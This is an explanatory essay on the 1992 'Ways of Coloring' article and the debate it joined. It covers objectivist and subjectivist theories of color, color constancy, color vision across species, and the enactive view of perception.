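# "Ways of Coloring" (1992): Thompson, Palacios and Varela's enactive account of color and the debate over it

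## What were the two rival accounts of color in 1992?

In "Ways of Coloring" (1992), the philosopher Evan Thompson and the biologists Adrian Palacios and Francisco Varela argued that color depends on an animal and its environment together, and is neither a physical property that things have on their own nor a state of the perceiver's brain. They concluded that perception guides an animal's activity in an environment that the activity itself largely determines, rather than recovering a world laid out in advance.

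The article appeared in the first issue of volume 15 of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1992). The journal prints a long "target article" together with short commentaries by other researchers and a reply from the authors. This article received thirty-three commentaries, several from people whose work it criticized or relied on, including the philosophers David Hilbert, Mohan Matthen and C. L. Hardin and the vision scientist Laurence Maloney. The authors titled their reply "On the ways to color".

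Thompson and Varela had begun working together some years before the article. In a blog post, "The Embodied Mind: An Introduction", Thompson recalls that Varela's laboratory in Paris was doing experiments on color vision in birds, and that Varela suggested he compare color vision across species to approach philosophical questions about perception. This led to Thompson's doctoral dissertation, *Colour Vision and the Comparative Argument* (1990), which already rejected both of the views that the 1992 article opposes. Varela and Thompson also published a joint paper on color vision that year. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), they and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch made color a central example of their "enactive approach", an account of perception and activity that the article returns to in its last part.

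In the modern debate, objectivism is the view that colors are physical properties of things, independent of any perceiver. Subjectivism is the view that colors are sensory qualities or neural states of the perceiver, and that outside objects have no color. The dispute is much older than "Ways of Coloring". In 1623 Galileo wrote that colors, like tastes and odors, reside only in consciousness and would disappear if living creatures did. Hardin (1998), in *Philosophy and Color*, finds the same idea in the Greek atomist Democritus, and the opposite view in Aristotle, who placed colors outside living creatures, in the interaction of light and matter.

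By 1992, objectivists were drawing on computer models of vision, while subjectivists drew on neurophysiology and on psychophysics, the measurement of how experience varies with the stimulus. Thompson and his co-authors therefore called the two positions "computational objectivism" and "neurophysiological subjectivism". Both are hard to understand without some of that science.

### Cones, opponent channels and color space

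The human retina contains three kinds of cone, the receptor cells that serve daylight vision. Each kind carries a different pigment, and the three pigments absorb best in the short-, medium- and long-wave parts of the visible spectrum. A cone's response varies only in strength and doesn't identify the wavelength absorbed. A dim light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can produce the same response as a bright light at one it absorbs badly. For any light falling on a small patch of retina, the visual system therefore has three values to work with, one from each kind of cone.

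Lights with quite different physical make-up can therefore look the same. In an example from Hardin, a mixture of light at 540 and 670 nanometers exactly matches a pure yellow light of 580 nanometers, though neither ingredient looks yellow. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. For the same reason, three independent lights in the right proportions can match any other light, and an animal that needs three lights to make these matches is called a trichromat.

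Cells further along the visual pathway add and subtract the cone signals. Vision scientists call a signal of this subtractive kind an opponent channel. One channel takes the long-wave response minus the medium-wave response, and signals red when the result is positive and green when it is negative. Another sets the long- and medium-wave cones together against the short-wave cones, and signals yellow or blue. A separate channel, without any such opposition, carries white and black. Suppose that a light produces long-, medium- and short-wave responses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and that the yellow-blue channel compares the last of these with the average of the other two. The red-green channel then stands at +0.2 and the yellow-blue channel at +0.4, and the light should look yellow with some red in it. (Real channels weight the cones less neatly.)

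This arrangement explains why there are reddish yellows and reddish blues but no reddish greens, since the red-green channel cannot be positive and negative at once. It also explains why some hues look pure. Watkins and Shech (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hole*, the opening chapter of a book on the metaphysics of color, describe a unique red as the experience a person has when the red-green channel responds positively and the yellow-blue channel is neutral. Orange is a binary hue, which means it looks like a mixture of red and yellow.

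A color space orders the colors a perceiver can see by their relations to one another. For humans, its dimensions are hue, saturation (how far a color is from gray) and brightness. Thompson and colleagues use the term for descriptions at several levels, from the receptor responses through the opponent channels to the colors as they appear, and they hold that the structure of the appearances varies with the structure of the visual system. They consider the likeness between opponent colors and opponent cells promising, but say that it leaves out many details and that vision science was still far from knowing how activity in many areas of the brain adds up to an experience of color.

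### Why color constancy is a hard problem

A white shirt looks white both at noon and under a yellowish lamp, although it sends very different light to the eye. This tendency of a thing's apparent color to stay roughly the same when the lighting changes is called color constancy. The shirt's surface spectral reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength, also stays the same. But the light that reaches the eye at each wavelength is the illumination multiplied by the reflectance. A signal of 0.2 could come from an illumination of 0.4 on a surface that reflects half of it, or from an illumination of 0.8 on a surface that reflects a quarter of it, and the two cases can't be distinguished from that signal alone.

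The cones then throw away more. Thompson and colleagues give the response of a receptor of type *i* at the place *r* as

Sᵢ(r) = ∫ Rᵢ(λ) · ρ(r, λ) · E(r, λ) dλ

where λ is wavelength, E the illumination, ρ the reflectance and Rᵢ the sensitivity of that type of receptor. In words: at every wavelength, multiply the light that falls on the surface by the share the surface reflects and by the receptor's sensitivity, then add up the products over the range the animal can see. That range is roughly 400 to 700 nanometers for primates, 310 to 590 for insects and 350 to 720 for birds. Three cone types yield three such sums, and from these the visual system would have to work back to two entire curves, E and ρ. Infinitely many pairs of curves fit. Only extra assumptions about the world can narrow them down.

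One such assumption is that natural lights and surfaces vary in only a few ways. Maloney and Wandell (1986) built a method on it in *Color constancy*. They treated every surface's reflectance curve as a weighted sum of the same few fixed curves, so the weights were enough to specify the reflectance. Earlier measurements gave them good reason to do this. Three fixed curves captured 99.2% of the variance among 150 color chips from the Munsell collection, a standard set of color samples, and the same three gave good approximations to 337 reflectances of natural objects. For daylight, three or four fixed curves were enough, for practical purposes, to match 622 measured spectra.

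If reflectances have two components and the unknown light has three, an eye needs three receptor types to work out both. With two types, it gains two measurements from each place in the scene, but each place also adds two unknowns, so no measurements are left for working out the light. A third type provides one extra measurement at each place. Four places then yield twelve measurements for eleven unknowns, eight for the surfaces and three for the light.

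Maloney and Wandell used that surplus in a two-step procedure. The first step is to plot the three receptor responses from each place as a point in a three-dimensional space. Under any one light, all the points lie on a single plane through the origin, and the tilt of the plane identifies the light. Once the light is known, the second step is to calculate the reflectances by ordinary algebra. In general, the eye needs one more receptor type than reflectance has components. Even then, it recovers the reflectances only up to a common factor, because the receptors respond exactly as before if the light doubles everywhere and every reflectance halves. The method therefore cannot distinguish the two ways of reaching 0.2 if the whole scene changes in the same proportion.

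Three cone types therefore recover two components of a surface's reflectance. Natural reflectances need three to six for a full description, according to measurements that Thompson and colleagues cite. The model therefore predicts that a human eye will miss some differences between surfaces and keep colors only approximately constant, as experiments going back to the 1930s had found.

### The case for computational objectivism

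Experimenters and modelers agreed that human color constancy is approximate, but disagreed about how to interpret its departures from perfect constancy. If the function of color vision is to recover reflectances, each departure is a mistake, naturally described as misperceiving the object's color. Maloney took this view in a 1985 report that Thompson and colleagues quote. He compared misjudging the true color of a surface to misjudging someone's height in an Ames room, a distorted room that makes people look taller or shorter than they are.

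In *Color and Color Perception*, Hilbert (1987) developed this outlook into a philosophical theory that identifies each color with a particular surface spectral reflectance. The theory is attractive because reflectance is a property of the object, and a physicist can measure it without reference to a perceiver. Reflectance also stays the same when the lighting changes, as most people suppose the color of a shirt does.

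Metamers seem to pose a problem for Hilbert's view that colors are reflectances. Two fabrics may match in daylight but clash under a shop's lamps, which raises the question of which impression is right. Hilbert's answer is that the fabrics had different colors all along, because their reflectances differ, and human eyes could not detect the difference in daylight. Ordinary color words don't distinguish colors this finely. "Red" names a broad kind of reflectance whose boundaries are arbitrary from the standpoint of physics and matter only because of how human vision works. Hilbert calls his position "anthropocentric realism", the view that colors exist independently of human beings, who perceive them in a limited and idiosyncratic way.

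That answer also makes disagreement between observers less of a problem. Watkins and Shech point out that water can feel cool to one swimmer and warm to another and still have a temperature that does not depend on either of them. In *The Metaphysics of Color*, they concede that objectivism is a minority opinion, but they still defend Hilbert on exact shades that nobody has names for, where the argument is strongest. If an observer sees a color difference between two objects, and the way the objects affect light explains it, they think it absurd to call the experience an illusion. On Hilbert's account, though, red and green are groupings that physics alone gives no reason to make, which is awkward for a theory that sets out to find colors in the physical world.

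Matthen reached a similar conclusion in 1988 by a different argument, which started from the premise that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Matthen relied on Edwin Land's retinex theory to identify the function of color vision. Retinex models compare the light from different places in a scene. They discard gradual changes, which usually come from the lighting, and keep abrupt ones, which usually mark a border between surfaces. The resulting values are close to reflectance. Matthen argued that if the function of color vision is to detect surface reflectance, then color is surface reflectance.

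### The case for neurophysiological subjectivism

Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988) is the main statement of the opposing view. *The Reality of Color Is Perception*, in *Nautilus*, credits the book with reviving Galileo's position using the opponent-process theory of the psychologists Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. Their theory explained color appearances by how the brain codes signals from the retina.

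Hardin argues, in part, that reflecting surfaces are only one of many causes of color experience. A rainbow has no surface, and a star shines with its own light. Afterimages are an even harder case for the objectivist. Someone who stares at a red patch and then looks at a white wall will see a greenish patch, though nothing on the wall reflects light as a green thing does. The patch still has a hue, a saturation and a brightness, which are all it needs to have a place in color space. Even if an objectivist calls it an illusion, a science of color has to explain it along with the green of a leaf, and the explanation lies in the state of the visual system. The neurophysiologist Semir Zeki, who studied how cells in the cortex respond to both surface colors and afterimage colors, concluded in 1983 that the nervous system constructs color, and that color is a property of the brain and not of the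 world outside.

Thompson and colleagues give more weight to Hardin's argument about the structure of hue. Some hues are unique and others binary, and red is opposed to green as yellow is to blue. Reflectances have no such structure. A reflectance curve can be high at one end and low at the other, but Hardin writes that it makes no sense to call it elementary as opposed to mixed. Grouping reflectances by the cone responses they produce accounts for metamers, which fall into the same group, but it does not explain the difference between a pure hue and a mixed one. That difference does have a counterpart in the opponent channels, which are inside the perceiver.

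Hardin also questions the definition of blue things as those that look blue to normal observers under standard conditions. This definition requires that such observers and conditions exist, but the right conditions for seeing the blue of a paint sample differ from those for seeing the blue of a star, and people with normal color vision differ widely over which stimulus is a blue with no trace of red or green.

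Hardin concluded from all this that objects outside the body have no colors. "Colored objects are illusions, but not unfounded illusions", he wrote in his 1988 book, because people are regularly in chromatic perceptual states, and these are neural states. Watkins and Shech observe that this conclusion makes every visual experience at least partly illusory. Hardin must also explain how a neural state can have the qualities that an object was supposed to have, since colors, in his own comparison, are not in brains as raisins are in cookies. The opponent channels explain why hues are related as they are, but do not yet show that an experience of red is nothing more than a pattern of activity in nerve cells.

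### What the authors accepted from each side

Thompson and colleagues accept Hardin's central criticism, that every attempt to sort color experiences by their physical stimuli is misguided. They also reject the idea that imperfect constancy is a failure. A machine built to recover reflectances could fairly be faulted for recovering them only roughly, but the human eye wasn't designed for that task and evolved through tinkering and trade-offs. An animal may also have a use for the color of the illumination, which the models are designed to discard, because it carries information about the weather and the time of day.

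Thompson, Palacios and Varela agree with the objectivists that a theory of color must attend to an animal's surroundings, but they think objectivists are wrong to describe those surroundings by properties that don't depend on the animal. They think Hardin's account focuses too narrowly on the perceiver, whose neural structure cannot by itself explain everything about color vision. They argue that an adequate theory must be both "experientialist", explaining color by reference to a perceiver's experience, and "ecological", explaining that experience by reference to the perceiver's environment.

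## What does color vision in other animals show about what color is?

Thompson and colleagues use a comparison of species, which they call the comparative argument, to argue that a theory of color must be both experientialist and ecological. Bees, goldfish, pigeons and people all have color vision, although their nervous systems have little in common beyond the receptor cells and they live in very different places. Their color vision also differs, and Thompson and colleagues think some of these differences don't correspond to anything in the surfaces the animals look at. If they are right, color can't be a property of the surfaces alone.

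### The evidence from bees, fishes and birds

Human trichromacy isn't the norm among animals. Squirrels, rabbits and some New World monkeys are dichromats, which need only two lights to match any other. Goldfish and turtles appear to be tetrachromats, which need four, and Thompson, Palacios and Varela suggest that pigeons and ducks may be pentachromats, which need five. Animals that need the same number of lights can still differ in which wavelengths they are sensitive to. Honeybees are trichromats, like people, but their vision extends into the ultraviolet, and some lights that people can see look the same to them as lights that people can't see.

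Part of the evidence comes from tests that measure how far apart the wavelengths of two pure lights must be before an animal can distinguish them. The gap is smallest where one receptor type's response is falling and its neighbor's is rising, because a small change in wavelength there greatly changes the balance between them. An animal with three receptor types should therefore have two regions of especially fine discrimination, and an animal with four should have three.

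| Animal | Wavelengths of best discrimination (nm) | The authors' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 470, 580 | Trichromat |
| Honeybee | 400, 490 | Trichromat |
| Goldfish | 400, 500, 610 | Tetrachromat |
| Pigeon | 390, 450, 540, 600 | At least a tetrachromat, perhaps a pentachromat |

Many of the cones in birds' eyes contain a drop of colored oil that filters the light before it reaches the pigment, so cones with the same pigment can differ in sensitivity. One pigeon pigment absorbs best at 567 nanometers, but the cones that contain it respond best at 567, 589 or 619, depending on the droplet. Pigeons, ducks and penguins have five known combinations of cone and droplet, and perching birds have at least four. Many birds also see ultraviolet light. Timothy Goldsmith found in 1980 that hummingbirds, unlike people, can distinguish light of 370 nanometers from darkness, and white light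 from white light that lacks its ultraviolet part.

Color-mixture experiments directly test the dimension of an animal's color vision by measuring how many lights it needs to make color matches. Palacios, Varela and their co-workers found evidence of tetrachromacy in pigeons with such experiments. Definitive proof of pentachromacy would require five-way mixtures, and Thompson, Palacios and Varela acknowledge that nobody had done that experiment.

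Little was known about how a pigeon's brain combines the signals from its cones, so Thompson, Palacios and Varela calculated what its opponent channels might be, using a method that Gershon Buchsbaum and Allan Gottschalk had introduced in 1983. Neighboring cone types absorb many of the same wavelengths, so their responses tend to rise and fall together. The method finds sums and differences of those responses that are uncorrelated with one another, which are given by the eigenvectors of the matrix of covariances between receptor types. For human cones, it yields channels that closely resemble white-black, red-green and yellow-blue. For goldfish, it yields one channel that adds all four responses and three that subtract some from others, and for pigeons, one achromatic channel and four opponent ones.

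Thompson and colleagues report that these channels correctly predict the animals' sensitivity, wavelength discrimination and color mixtures. But they explain in an appendix that they adjusted the weight of each receptor type until the channels fitted the experiments, so the agreement is much less impressive than a prediction made in advance.

Later work has supported four dimensions better than five. In *Tetrachromatic color vision in goldfish*, Neumeyer (1992) presented evidence for tetrachromacy from the kind of mixture experiment the article had called for, using fish trained to tell two test fields apart. In 1989 she and a colleague had found that goldfish switch between trichromatic and tetrachromatic vision as the lighting changes, so even the number of dimensions can vary within one animal. Vision scientists now generally classify birds as tetrachromats too, and a fifth dimension in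 pigeons remains unproved.

The number of receptor types an animal has can also be a poor guide to the number of dimensions in its color space. Gerald Jacobs, in a commentary on the article, cited a 1989 report of at least ten types in the eye of a mantis shrimp. If each type added a dimension, the animal's color space would have at least ten. But when Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested mantis shrimps in 2014, the animals could distinguish two wavelengths only if they were roughly 12 to 25 nanometers apart, far worse than human performance. The researchers proposed that mantis shrimps recognize a color by which receptors it excites, without comparing the receptors' responses as other animals do to make fine distinctions.

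### Why some color spaces don't translate into others

Human color words are a poor guide to what a pigeon sees. Wright and Cummings found in 1971 that pigeons put wavelengths on either side of 540 nanometers into different hue categories, where people see no boundary. So although pigeons are very good at distinguishing wavelengths near 600 nanometers, which people see as orange, they may not be seeing shades of orange.

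Color spaces are even harder to translate between when they differ in dimension. Thompson and colleagues call a four-dimensional color space and a three-dimensional one incommensurable, because no mapping from the larger space to the smaller can preserve every distinction. One could reply that people see a simplified version of what a goldfish sees, much as a shadow is a flat version of a solid object. Thompson and colleagues answer that four dimensions can be projected onto three in many ways, and that the spaces themselves give no reason to prefer one.

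If four numbers describe each color, the method used to reduce them to three determines which colors count as the same. Suppose color A is (2, 1, 3, 0), B is (2, 1, 0, 3) and C is (2, 1, 3, 3). Dropping the last number turns both A and C into (2, 1, 3), while B stays distinct. Adding the last two numbers together instead turns both A and B into (2, 1, 3), while C stays distinct.

Thompson, Palacios and Varela regard bee and human color spaces as commensurable, since both have three dimensions and their points can be matched one to one. But matching the points also requires a choice of axes, and they note that the axes differ even between animals with the same number of dimensions. The lack of a unique translation is therefore a problem for bees and people too. When the number of dimensions differs, some distinctions are also unavoidably lost.

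An objectivist can accept that loss. In Maloney and Wandell's model, each additional receptor type allows an eye to recover one more component of reflectance, so a goldfish might detect more about a surface than a person does. To refute objectivism, Thompson, Palacios and Varela need to show that the hues themselves differ between species, which requires claims about what animals experience.

### From discrimination to experience

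Thompson and colleagues accept that an animal could discriminate wavelengths without experiencing color. Similarly, some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can discriminate wavelengths in the blind part of their visual field but report no experience of color there.

Thompson, Palacios and Varela suggest that an animal that experiences color should show color constancy and color contrast as well as discrimination. Color contrast is the effect by which a color changes with the colors around it or just before it. Experimenters have found both constancy and contrast in bees, goldfish and pigeons. Thompson and his colleagues treat these two abilities as necessary for color experience, which leaves open whether they are sufficient. They conclude only that it is reasonable to suppose that these animals, especially the birds and fishes, experience color.

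Thompson, Palacios and Varela describe what a tetrachromat might see by imagining a third opponent channel added to the two in human color vision. The two human channels supply four basic hues, and the third would add two more, which they call *p* and *q*. Binary hues like orange, which combine basic hues from two channels, would come in twelve pairings instead of the human four. There would also be eight ternary hues, each combining one basic hue from each of the three channels, such as red, yellow and *p*. A dichromat, with one channel, has two basic hues and no binary ones.

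This arithmetic applies to a goldfish only if its brain opposes signals the way the theory says a human brain does. Thompson, Palacios and Varela call their proposal "imaginative speculation" because too little was known about how fish and birds process color beyond the retina.

It was easier to test whether other animals see "nonspectral" colors, which no single wavelength can produce. Purple is nonspectral because it requires a strong response from the short- and long-wave cones without a strong response from the medium-wave cones between them. An animal with an additional ultraviolet cone could have three nonspectral colors: red with blue, green with ultraviolet, and red with ultraviolet. Thompson and colleagues wrote that evidence of animals treating these mixtures as colors would greatly strengthen their case. Stoddard, Eyster, Hogan and colleagues reported such evidence in *Wild hummingbirds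 discriminate nonspectral colors* (2020). The wild hummingbirds learned which of two colored lights marked a feeder with sugar water, and could distinguish mixtures such as ultraviolet and green from either component alone. This is good evidence of a fourth dimension in what birds can discriminate. The experiment doesn't show whether ultraviolet-green looks like a mixture of two hues to a hummingbird, and it gives no evidence of ternary hues.

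### Is a new hue even conceivable?

Some philosophers have argued that the idea of a new hue makes no sense. The hues humans see form a closed order, in which every hue has neighbors and there is no gap for a new one. These philosophers say that anything without a place in that order is not a color.

Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, agrees that the human color order has no room for another basic hue, and concludes that a new hue would need a new color space. He requires that this space have its own closed order of hue, saturation and lightness, and that a path of resemblance lead to it from at least one familiar hue.

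Thompson's example is Fred, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred consistently sorts ripe tomatoes that look alike to everyone else into two groups. Thompson argues that Fred must see a whole category of hue that other people lack, rather than just extra shades of red. Fred differs from other people as a person with normal vision differs from someone who is red-green color-blind. A person with unusually sensitive eyes, by contrast, might notice a shade of blue that others miss, but it would still be a blue.

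In a commentary on "Ways of Coloring", J. van Brakel objected that the extra quality a pigeon perceives might not be a hue but some other visual quality, such as a special luster. The requirement of a path of resemblance is an answer to this objection, and it works well enough for Fred, who sees all the ordinary hues and can describe how the new ones compare with them. It is much harder to apply to pigeons, because they can't describe their colors, their hue categories have different boundaries from ours, and none of the article's experiments shows that a pigeon's color space includes any human hue.

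Thompson also doubts that hues have to come in opposed pairs. In some highly abnormal viewing conditions, observers have reported seeing reddish greens and yellowish blues. If opposition isn't essential to hue, a new hue need not have an opposite, and the conjecture of six basic hues is unsupported.

It is still an open question whether human tetrachromats see finer gradations of the familiar colors or radically new ones, two possibilities that Newall (2025) distinguishes in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat*. Thompson, Palacios and Varela had already rejected the first in 1992, arguing that seeing in four dimensions differs from discriminating more finely in three. This is true of discrimination, but it settles what a tetrachromat experiences only if experience has as many dimensions as discrimination does, which is part of what is in dispute.

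### The argument from external irreducibility

The authors' main argument against identifying color with reflectance comes from Hardin, and they extend it to other species. They call it the argument from external irreducibility. It has five steps:

1. Any color other than black, white or gray must be a hue.
2. A hue must be unique or binary (or, for some animals, ternary).
3. So if hues are physical properties, those physical properties must divide up in the same way.
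4. Light waves and surface reflectances, which don't depend on any organism, do not divide up in this way.
5. So color is not a property of this kind.

Comparing species strengthens the argument. With no change in its reflectance, a surface that looks orange to most people can look plain yellow to someone who is red-green color-blind, and might have a ternary hue for a tetrachromat.

An objectivist could reject the early steps and say that only perceived color has this structure, while physical color is reflectance. Thompson and colleagues reply that the objectivist is then replacing the concept of color used in vision science without giving a reason. Their reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on vision science. They say that the first two steps describe how vision science specifies color and are not meant to analyze the everyday concept.

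Step four is open to question. Several objectivists, including Hilbert and Matthen, had looked for the missing structure in Land's retinex model, which gives each color a position on three axes, one for each cone type. "Ways of Coloring" objects that the axes measure lightness, which is itself a sensation, and that three lightness values don't distinguish unique hues from binary ones.

Hilbert later developed a better answer with the philosopher Alex Byrne, and they defended it in *Response to commentators on "Color realism and color science"* (2003). They propose that visual experience represents objects as having "hue magnitudes" in various proportions. People see an orange object as having the red and yellow magnitudes in roughly equal amounts, and a unique red object as having the red magnitude alone. The magnitudes are physical properties. Roughly, a surface has some of the red magnitude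 if, under a neutral light, it would excite the long-wave cones more than the medium-wave cones. A surface that produced +0.2 in the red-green channel and +0.4 in the yellow-blue channel would have one part red to two parts yellow.

If this works, step four is too strong. Reflectances do fall into unique and binary kinds, and a tomato belongs to its kind even when nobody is looking at it. But no physicist would draw those particular boundaries without knowing about human cones, and boundaries based on a pigeon's cones would fall elsewhere. The tomato would then always have both the hue magnitudes that people see and a different set that pigeons see. In this form, objectivism is compatible with the comparative evidence, but it must allow that things have many more colors than any one species can see. It also needs facts about perceivers to pick out which physical properties are the colors.

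Both the argument and this reply draw on opponent-process theory, which has become less secure. John Mollon and Gabriele Jordan wrote in 1997 that most color scientists agreed that opponent cells early in the visual system do not correspond to red-green and yellow-blue processes. Researchers have not identified any cells that do correspond to the experience of a unique red. Some researchers who study color naming have also concluded that opponent hues should not be used to explain how cultures divide up the colors.

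Step two can still be true as a claim about how colors look, since orange may look like a mixture whatever the neurons are doing. But it would then have less support from the science that Thompson and colleagues meant to base it on. Hardin's subjectivism has a similar problem, because it also relied on the opponent channels. The conjecture about ternary hues is the weakest, since a third opponent channel was the only reason to expect them.

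## Does an animal's activity help determine the world it sees?

The argument from external irreducibility is about hues, so an objectivist could accept much of it and still insist that a tomato has a skin, with some reflectance at every point, whatever kind of eye looks at it. Thompson, Palacios and Varela argue, however, that what counts as a surface may also depend on the animal that is looking. In the last part of their article, they extend this idea to everything an animal sees around it.

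### The argument from perceiver-relativity

Computer models of color constancy usually start with a scene that someone has already divided into surfaces, and calculate the reflectance of each. An animal's visual system has to divide the scene itself. D'Zmura and Lennie noted in 1986 that a visual system can't match lights to objects until it has done this, and they proposed that color vision helps it divide the scene.

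Rubin and Richards had suggested one way this could work, by comparing the light on the two sides of an edge at two wavelengths. Suppose one side measures 0.6 at a long wavelength and 0.4 at a middle one. If the other side is the same material in shadow, both numbers fall, perhaps to 0.3 and 0.2. If the other side measures 0.4 and 0.5, the first number has fallen but the second has risen. A shadow rarely causes that, so the edge probably marks a change of material. The result depends on which wavelengths an animal can compare. If a petal reflects ultraviolet light at its rim but not at its center, a bee can see the boundary, while a person sees a plain petal.

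Thompson and colleagues build the argument from perceiver-relativity on this role of color vision:

1. Color vision helps to divide a scene into distinct surfaces and objects.
2. Color vision varies considerably among animals.
3. So the way animals divide a scene probably varies as well.
4. So a theory of perception has to specify what counts as an object's surface in relation to the perceiving animal.

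They call the argument conditional because it rests on a conjecture that needs more research on the brains and habitats of different species. Step three is the weak point, because differences in brightness also mark edges, and people recognize nearly all the same objects in a black-and-white photograph as in a color one. Two species with very different color vision might divide most of a scene the same way and differ only over petals and feathers.

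Even if step three is right, the conclusion applies only to surfaces as perception theory describes them. Thompson and colleagues set this limit themselves, and they grant that a physicist can specify the reflectance at any point in a scene. An objectivist can say that the ultraviolet boundary is on the petal all along, and that bees detect it but people don't. Thompson and colleagues answer that a physical description contains changes at many scales, from the grain of the petal to the outline of the flower, and doesn't identify any of them as the edge of an object. The visual system does that when it combines the changes into one contour.

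This is a good objection to models that assume the scene is already divided up. But it shows only that an animal picks out some physical differences and ignores others. Those differences could still exist independently of the animal, which is all that someone who identifies color with reflectance needs.

Hardin, the main subjectivist, agrees that seeing colors and seeing shapes are closely connected, but thinks that visible shapes have counterparts in the physical world and colors don't. Thompson and colleagues reply that the shape an observer picks out also depends on the observer's interests and capacities, so color and shape have the same status. An objectivist could use that reply to argue that if a petal's outline is real even though only some animals pick it out, its color may be real in the same way.

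### Perception as the guidance of activity

Thompson and colleagues compare two views of perception by asking which came first, the world or the image. In the "chicken position", the world comes first and casts images on the eye, and the visual system must recover the world from them. This is the assumption of inverse optics, the research program that treats vision as working backward from an image to the scene that produced it. In the "egg position", the perceptual system projects a world of its own, whose apparent reality only reflects the system's internal laws. Thompson and colleagues reject both positions and say that animal and world determine each other, as chicken and egg do.

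Thompson, Palacios and Varela object in particular to the way inverse optics separates perception from action. Inverse optics treats perception as a process that ends in beliefs about the surroundings, after which the animal may or may not move. On their enactive approach, perceiving is part of guiding movement, and a theory of vision should start from the patterns that link an animal's senses to its muscles.

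The psychologist James Gibson had already connected perception with activity. He said that animals perceive "affordances", the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer them. *Color Relationism and Enactive Ontology* (Pace Giannotta, 2018) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting only to an animal that can sit on it. Gibson was also a direct realist, who held that animals pick up information from the light around them without sensations in between.

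Thompson and colleagues keep Gibson's emphasis on guided activity but reject his direct realism. In their view, Gibson exaggerated how far stable patterns in the stimulation of the eye specify the environment, and neglected the nervous system, which can shape different environments for different animals. They also think he wrongly assumed that the only alternative to direct realism was the theory that people perceive private mental images called sense data. They treat the nervous system as self-organizing, meaning that its order comes from its own activity as well as its input. They also treat the environment as partly a result of what the animal does, whereas Gibson treated it as the setting for that activity.

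Thompson and colleagues use Rodney Brooks's robots as their example from engineering. Brooks built the robots out of layers, each of which connects sensing to some activity. They got about by continually updating these connections instead of representing features of the world that a designer had specified in advance. This is good evidence that a system can act successfully without first reconstructing its surroundings, but not that the surroundings depend on the system, since the walls of Brooks's laboratory were there before the robots. Thompson and colleagues object to the assumption that an animal has to recover a world that is already labeled, not to abstract analyses of visual tasks or artificial vision in general.

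Thompson and colleagues take a biological example from birds, whose eyes have two regions of densely packed nerve cells, one for the view ahead and one for the view to the side. In experiments, birds looked straight ahead at still or slow things and sideways at fast ones. The two views also differ in depth of focus and in sensitivity to wavelength. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the bird "enacts" one world to the front and another to the side, rather than assembling a single image like the one people see. The evidence suggests that bird vision is organized around different activities, but talk of two worlds goes further than the experiments, because a pigeon that spots a seed from the side and turns to peck it must treat the seed as the same thing in both views.

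### Three meanings of codetermination

Thompson and colleagues call the relation between animals and environments "codetermination," a word that can cover claims of very different strength. A modest claim is that animals change their surroundings over the course of evolution. Another is that each animal selects, from what is physically there, the features that matter to it. The most radical is that perceiver and world do not exist independently of each other.

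The evidence that animals change their surroundings is strong. Bees feed from flowers, and flowers need bees to carry their pollen, so flowers benefit from being conspicuous to bees and bees benefit from recognizing flowers from a distance. Thompson and colleagues infer that bees see ultraviolet because it helps them find flowers that reflect it, and that flowers reflect ultraviolet because bees can see it. If the ancestors of bees could see ultraviolet before there were flowers, then flowers adapted to bees more than bees adapted to flowers, but insect vision would still help explain the colors of a meadow. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey pointed out in 1984 that most of the world's colors come from the pigments of plants and animals, and that there would be very little color if no animal had evolved to see it.

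There is also good evidence that an animal's way of life shapes which parts of its surroundings it responds to. Deep-sea fishes have a single visual pigment, most sensitive at around 470 to 490 nanometers. Some fishes that produce their own light have a different pigment, most sensitive between 513 and 539 nanometers, which matches the light they give off. In a 1989 study of birds, Partridge and co-workers found that a species' way of life predicts the oil droplets in its cones better than its family relationships do. The common tern, a predator, has many red and yellow droplets in the upper part of its retina, while the barn swallow, which catches insects, has many clear ones. In *Colour vision, evolution, and perceptual content* (1995), Thompson concluded that the differences among animals don't converge on detecting any single kind of environmental property.

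Pace Giannotta defends the most radical claim as the original meaning of the enactive approach. The claim comes from *The Embodied Mind*, which describes mind and world as arising together through "dependent co-origination", an idea from the Madhyamaka school of Buddhist philosophy. The school's founder, Nagarjuna, argued that nothing in experience exists independently of everything else. On this reading, perceiver and environment are two aspects of one process, and neither exists before it. Pace Giannotta therefore distinguishes the approach from the later "sensorimotor" theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who also explain seeing as an exploratory activity but say that a wall's redness is in the environment.

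The case for this reading relies heavily on the link between color and shape. An animal sees an object's boundaries by detecting differences in color, and which differences it can detect depends on its body. Pace Giannotta infers that shapes and boundaries can't be objective features of a world that is already there. But the argument from perceiver-relativity was defensible because it was restricted to the theory of perception, and Pace Giannotta drops that restriction.

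Coevolution doesn't support the radical claim either. To explain ultraviolet flowers by natural selection, a biologist has to assume that some petals reflected more ultraviolet than others and that insects visited those more often. This explanation requires petals and insects to have properties before they affect each other. Pace Giannotta recognizes that one could read the bee example in this ordinary way, and draws further support for the radical claim from Edmund Husserl's phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. That may be a good reason to accept the claim, but it isn't evidence from color vision.

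The wording of the 1992 article also favors a weaker reading. Thompson and colleagues describe the interaction of organism and environment as reciprocal "though not symmetrical", while Pace Giannotta approvingly quotes a description of Nagarjuna's view as a "symmetric relation of mutual dependence". Thompson and colleagues also say that what an animal perceives depends on physical constraints such as reflectance, on its sensory and motor activity, and on its evolutionary history, all of which are necessary. By including physical constraints, they seem to accept that something constrains the animal.

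### Dennett on time scales and circular definitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supported Thompson, Palacios and Varela but thought they sometimes overstated their objections. In *Hitting the Nail on the Head*, Dennett (1992) pointed out that organisms create their visual environment almost entirely over evolutionary time. Living things also produced the chemical make-up of the atmosphere, yet a biologist studying how an animal breathes can safely treat the air as constant. Similarly, the colors of objects have evolved together with color vision, but looking at a berry doesn't alter it. The objectivist can therefore treat the environment as constant while studying how an animal perceives it.

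This is a serious correction to the claim in "Ways of Coloring" that the activity that vision guides largely determines an animal's environment. The claim is plausible over thousands of generations of bees and flowers, but much less so for one bee on one afternoon. Some animals are exceptions, such as fish that produce their own light and so change what reaches their eyes while they are looking. But even these fish don't change the reflectances of the things around them.

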